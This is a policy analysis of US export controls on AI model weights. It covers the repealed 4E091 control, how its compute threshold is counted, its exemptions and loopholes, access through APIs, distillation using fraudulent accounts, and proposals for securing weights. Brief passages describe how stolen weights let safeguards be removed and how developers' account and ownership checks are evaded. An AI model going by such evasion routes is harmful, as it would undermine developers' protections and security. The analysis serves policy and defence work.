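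The February 17, 2027 deadline will provide the first evidence of how well the rule works. By then, every foreign data center that was serving a Chinese company above the limit in November should have a license or have reduced the service. BIS can compare the applications with the list of countries and rentals that its enforcement staff began compiling in August 2026. If Tencent's and ByteDance's known providers apply but few others do, either the press had already found most of the large rentals or many providers are hoping that BIS won't ask about theirs.

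## Controls on AI model weights and what the chip rules teach

The November 2026 rule also removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created this control, classification number 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and never enforced it. Training a strong model takes chips, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can skip the training.

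BIS worried about adversaries obtaining model weights because the design of a leading model is often public or possible to work out, so the weights may be the only part an adversary lacks. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. BIS warned that a terrorist group with a copy might have permanent access to the model's full abilities.

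### What 4E091 covered

The control applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for ability because the two tend to rise together and developers set a computing budget before training starts. It expected models at that threshold to make dangerous activities much easier. It left out models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

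The regulation explains how to count the operations, using a very simple network with N weights. Each piece of training data passes forward through the network, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

operations = 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion active weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion words and word fragments. That is slightly more text than DeepSeek used to train V3, which has far fewer active weights. The count includes later stages such as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for particular tasks, but excludes collecting and cleaning the data.

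Exporters would have needed a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved licenses for the 18 allied countries and territories and refused them for everywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could have used an exception to keep copies anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau if they met certain security requirements. The exception mattered to American developers, which may need copies in foreign data centers to serve customers there quickly.

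The control also covered many models trained abroad. Suppose a French developer trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Norway. The developer would have needed a license to send the weights to a bank in Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model. BIS treated the data center as a kind of factory and the chips as a major part of it, so the weights counted as a product of American technology. Fine-tuning the model on other chips would not have removed the license requirement.

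BIS would have had trouble enforcing that provision. A customs officer can look up a chip's specifications but cannot tell from a file of weights how many operations went into training the model, and developers usually keep that number secret from competitors. BIS would have depended on foreign companies to count the operations honestly and then apply for a license from a government that had no other role in their business.

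### Published weights

A developer that published its weights for anyone to download would not have needed a license, however large the model. The EAR generally do not cover published information, and BIS thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now." Small companies and independent researchers could use open models, and BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations.

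If an American developer had wanted to provide the weights of its closed model to one hospital in India, BIS would normally have refused an export license. Under the exemption, the developer could have put the same weights on a public website, where both the hospital and the People's Liberation Army could have downloaded them without a license. Developers that sell access to their models have a strong reason not to publish, because they would lose that revenue. But a company that makes its money elsewhere, for example from advertising or chips, might have found publication easier than applying for licenses.

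BIS also exempted closed models built on published ones if the developer added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of its own training, or 25 percent of a larger reference figure if that was higher. The first limit alone is more than seven times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The exemption was meant for companies that adapt open models to a particular job, but it allowed much more training than that requires.

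A further exemption could have weakened the control over time. BIS did not want to restrict a closed model if anyone could download a better one, so it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If a company published a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations to match, all closed models trained with fewer operations, including its competitors', would have become exempt too.

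No one knows whether developers would have published more model weights to avoid licenses, because the control never operated. The history of the chip rules gives some reason to think they would have. Nvidia spent considerable sums designing the A800 and H20 around the exact wording of 3A090, while publishing a file costs almost nothing.

### Repeal and what has followed

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights as well as its chip provisions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the weights control, 4E091, among the rule's main parts. The text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months.

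BIS had tried earlier to remove parts of the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the government's published agenda, the withdrawn rule would have rescinded portions of the Diffusion Rule, and BIS intended to issue a simpler framework for deploying American AI abroad securely.

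The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091, the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster lists what BIS kept from the Diffusion Rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the provision on foreign-made chips, but mentions no replacement for the weights control. Closed weights presumably still fall under the general rules, so a developer could not send them to an organization on the Entity List or knowingly supply them for a weapons program. But the specific license requirement for sending them to an ordinary company in China is gone.

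Later in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill, which would ban exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China and seems wide enough to include weights. The condition on weights in BIS's January 2026 rule on H200s is much narrower. It covers only models trained on chips that a licensed Chinese buyer rents out, and no comparable restriction applies to the best American models.

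### Using a model without receiving it

The January 2025 rule did not restrict access to models over the internet. Most customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They pay to send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another.

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and runs it in Oregon. A software company in Singapore, owned by a Shanghai company, wants to use it. If BIS had enforced 4E091, the developer would have needed a license to send the Singapore company the weights. BIS would have been expected to refuse, and the exception for allied companies would not have applied because the parent is Chinese.

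The company could still have opened an account and used the model through the API to write software, analyze documents or carry out long tasks. BIS wrote that it wanted people worldwide to be able to use even the most advanced models this way. Allowing it was consistent with the agency's 2014 letter on software that customers use without downloading.

This resembles the cloud gap in the chip rules, but the developer has much more control than a company that rents out bare chips. Every request passes through the developer's software, so the developer can refuse to answer a question about nerve agents, record who asked, and close the account. The customer cannot remove the safeguards directly or keep using the model after losing access. If the main worry is a terrorist group getting an unrestricted copy, it makes sense to allow API access while restricting the weights.

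It makes less sense if the aim is to slow Chinese companies or the Chinese military in general. A request to improve a logistics program can look the same whether it comes from a supermarket or an army, and the answer is equally useful to both. The developer could refuse all Chinese-owned customers, but 4E091 did not require it to.

Since the repeal, the developer may generally send the weights to the company in Singapore without a license, as long as the company is not on the Entity List and the developer knows of no prohibited use. The company would also need chips to run the model. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which have only 2 percent of the computing power that a foreign data center can provide to a Chinese company without a license. The developer would almost certainly refuse to hand over its most valuable property,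 but export controls would generally not require it to refuse.

It is unclear whether the November rule could apply to the API instead. The rule covers indirect access to computing power, and every answer takes some computing. But the customer is buying answers, and the developer decides which chips produce them. In the example, the chips are in Oregon, so there is no export for BIS to control. If they were in Malaysia and BIS counted API use, few customers would reach the limit of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Running a model with 100 billion active weights at 10 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could produce about 32 billion words and word fragments a day.

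### Training on a model's answers

A customer can also save a model's answers and use them to train its own model. This technique, called distillation, can pass on some of the capabilities that the original developer spent a great deal of money to build, without copying the weights. The customer keeps the new model even if the developer closes the account.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might exceed in a few weeks.

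If each exchange contained 2,000 words and word fragments, the total would be 32 billion, about what the 758 H100s in the example could produce in one day. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, they would cost $320,000, about a thousandth of Heim and Egan's minimum estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because a developer still has to train its own model before the answers are much use. But a limit on computing power is a poor way to stop distillation, because distillation uses very little of the original developer's computing power.

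BIS had anticipated the problem in 4E091. If more than 10 percent of a new model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations used to produce that data toward the new model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count all the operations used to train it. A Chinese developer that trained a small model mostly on Claude's answers might therefore have had to count Claude's training too, which could have pushed the small model over the threshold.

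The 10 percent limit would probably have missed the kind of distillation Anthropic described. For a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, 32 billion words and word fragments would be about 0.2 percent of the training text. Developers typically use a stronger model's answers in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference. The developer could also have avoided the provision by publishing the answers first or by publishing its own weights, as DeepSeek did with V3.

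Even when it applied, the provision would have required a license only to move the new model. A Chinese company that trained and used the model in Hangzhou would have had little reason to send the weights elsewhere.

### How the threshold aged

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at the time. If 4E091 had been in force, it would not have covered the weights of these models.

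backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. That matters because 4E091 counted those stages too. A reply to the post adds that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above the threshold. The control might therefore still have covered the best weights, but few of the models just behind them.

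Nvidia deliberately kept its chips for China below BIS's limits, but Anthropic had no reason to stay below 10^26 operations, since nobody was enforcing the control. Better methods let it train stronger models with less computing. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 10^25 two years later.

Better methods could automatically loosen the control on model weights, but not tighten it. As published models improved, more closed models would become exempt. But BIS specified that the number of operations used to compare closed models with published ones should not fall when methods became more efficient, because it wanted exporters to have certainty. 4E091 also had no provision that automatically lowered the basic threshold of 10^26 operations.

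Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold for regulating large AI developers in general. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 would still be below the proposed threshold, since its training used about a third as many operations.

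A lower compute threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more ordinary models and would have to be lowered again. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's abilities as well as the size of its training run. Abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can measure them only after training has begun, and tests can miss some of them. A count of operations lets a company know in advance whether it will need a license.

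Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to set limits on their own progress, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. More efficient training lowers the loss, so a limit based on it would not go out of date the way a count of operations does. But in the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve science problems and write code. Pretraining loss does not measure these skills, so a control based on it alone would miss much of what makes a model's weights worth stealing.

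### Location and ownership

BIS included a headquarters test in 4E091, its control on model weights, from the start, modeled on the one in its chip rules. A Chinese company could not have avoided the license requirement by routing the weights to a subsidiary in Germany, because the license exception that covered Germany was open only to companies whose ultimate parent was headquartered in the US or an allied country.

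The control on weights also worked better inside the United States than the chip rules did. BIS classified weights as technology, so its rule on deemed exports could apply to them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Virginia could buy H100s for its staff to use, but it might have needed a license before giving its Chinese engineers a controlled model's weights. BIS exempted the staff of American and allied companies, so a Chinese engineer at Google would not have been affected.

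Developers have had to write their own rules for access through an API. In September 2025 Anthropic closed a gap in its terms that had let subsidiaries use its services, by excluding companies more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China. It later reported fraudulent accounts, which suggests that ownership rules do not stop customers who lie about who they are.

### How weights differ from chips

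Once weights have left the developer, they are much harder to control than chips. The file in the earlier example, with a trillion weights of one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. It would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

| | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making another | needs an advanced factory | needs only a copy of the file |
| After one leak | the buyer has a fixed number of chips | the holder can make any number of copies |
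| Where officials can check | factories, ports and data centers | computers that hold the file |
| Who gains from a transfer | the manufacturer and the buyer | often only the thief |
| Free distribution | rare | common among some developers |

Partial enforcement is therefore less useful for weights than for chips. Stopping half of the H100s that smugglers try to bring into China leaves Chinese developers with fewer H100s, but a thief who steals a model's weights once has the whole model, even if the developer stopped 99 earlier attempts. BIS made a similar point to justify its strict licensing policy, noting that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously."

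A thief still needs chips to use the weights, so controls on chips limit the damage. Two servers might be enough to run one copy of the model for a small group, but a company would need thousands of chips to serve millions of people, and even more to train an improved version. Chip controls therefore hinder a company that wants to compete with the original developer more than a small group that wants help with a weapon.

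Licenses also affect chips and weights differently. Nvidia makes money by selling as many chips as it can, so without a license requirement it would sell more to China. The developers of the strongest closed models make money by keeping their weights secret and charging for the models' outputs. They rarely want to export the weights to a customer, and someone who steals them will not apply for a license. The part of 4E091 most likely to make a difference was therefore the security requirements for copies stored abroad.

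Controls on model weights would be easier to enforce than chip controls in one respect. BIS has to follow millions of chips through distributors, server makers and data centers in many countries. Only a few companies have closed models near the frontier, and they know where they keep their own copies. At least until the first theft, a government that wanted to protect those files would have far fewer places to inspect.

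Requiring a license to publish weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a problem that hardly comes up with chips. Courts considered a similar question when the government restricted the publication of encryption software in the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

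The argument that weights are protected speech is weaker than the same argument for source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer was thinking. But researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and a developer could argue that a license requirement would stop it from taking part in that research. The government can regulate even protected speech to some extent, so the outcome is hard to predict. BIS avoided the question in 4E091 by exempting anything a developer published.

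### Proposals to control access and answers

The Remote Access Security Act might let BIS require licenses for some uses of a model over the internet. The bill covers the remote use of items, and weights are arguably an item because the EAR can treat them as technology. If the Commerce Secretary found that use of a certain model posed a serious risk, BIS could then restrict an API customer in Beijing as well as a company renting chips. Supporters of the bill have mostly talked about chips, so a court might want clearer evidence that Congress meant to cover models.

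The main objection to a ban is that Chinese customers can use Chinese models or download open ones, and a ban would give them more reason to do so. A second is that the developer could no longer see what these customers ask. Both resemble the objections to restricting rented chips, but they are stronger for models, because a good open model, unlike a Blackwell chip, is easy to copy.

A milder proposal would require developers to check the identity of customers who make heavy use of their strongest models. This would help against distillation, which needs many answers, without affecting casual users. But the accounts Anthropic reported had modest use on average, so to catch them a developer would have to check small customers too or notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike. Resellers and shell companies could also get around identity checks, as they could with cloud providers.

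Developers can make distillation harder without knowing who the customer is. They can limit how many requests an account makes, look for suspiciously similar questions, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. They could also share information about suspicious accounts with each other. Each measure burdens honest customers. A company that checks a model's work may need to see its reasoning, and a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model for bias may look much like someone copying it.

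Controlling the answers themselves would be harder. Most are ordinary text or software, which the customer may publish, translate or mix with other data. An export control on all of them would restrict a lot of harmless writing, and BIS would have trouble proving that a particular model had been trained on them. Acting against a company caught using fraudulent accounts, for example by adding it to the Entity List, would be more practical. This would not remove what the company's model had gained from the answers, but it could make chips and other American goods harder for the company to get.

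### Proposals to secure weights

Because theft is a greater danger than sale, some of the most useful proposals concern computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one meant to withstand the most capable governments. A regulator could require stronger protection as models become more dangerous.

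Developers object that the highest security levels would be expensive and slow down their research, since many employees need to work with the weights every day. Some of the necessary technology still needs development. A requirement that applied only to American companies might put them behind foreign competitors. But a developer whose weights are stolen also loses much of its lead, so good security is partly in its own interest. The case for regulation is that the developer would bear only some of the damage if a foreign military or a terrorist group got the weights.

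One inexpensive way to make model weights harder to steal relies on their large size. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed that developers strictly limit how much data can leave the servers that hold a model. Text answers are small, so a low limit could still let them through. If a server could send only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to extract a terabyte of weights, even if the server sent no answers during that time. A data center that serves millions of customers would need a higher limit, and the limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive. It would work best combined with tight restrictions on who can enter the building and copy files.

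BIS could also bring back a license requirement with a lower threshold, perhaps only for companies headquartered in China and other D:5 countries. That would avoid most of the friction with allies that the worldwide version would have caused. But it would do little, since the leading American developers already keep their best weights from Chinese companies and a narrow rule would still exempt published models.

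Export rules also can't set security standards for the copies of model weights that American developers keep in the United States, which include many of their most valuable ones. BIS could attach conditions to copies sent abroad, as it did in 4E091, but the government would need a law regulating the developers themselves to cover the domestic copies.
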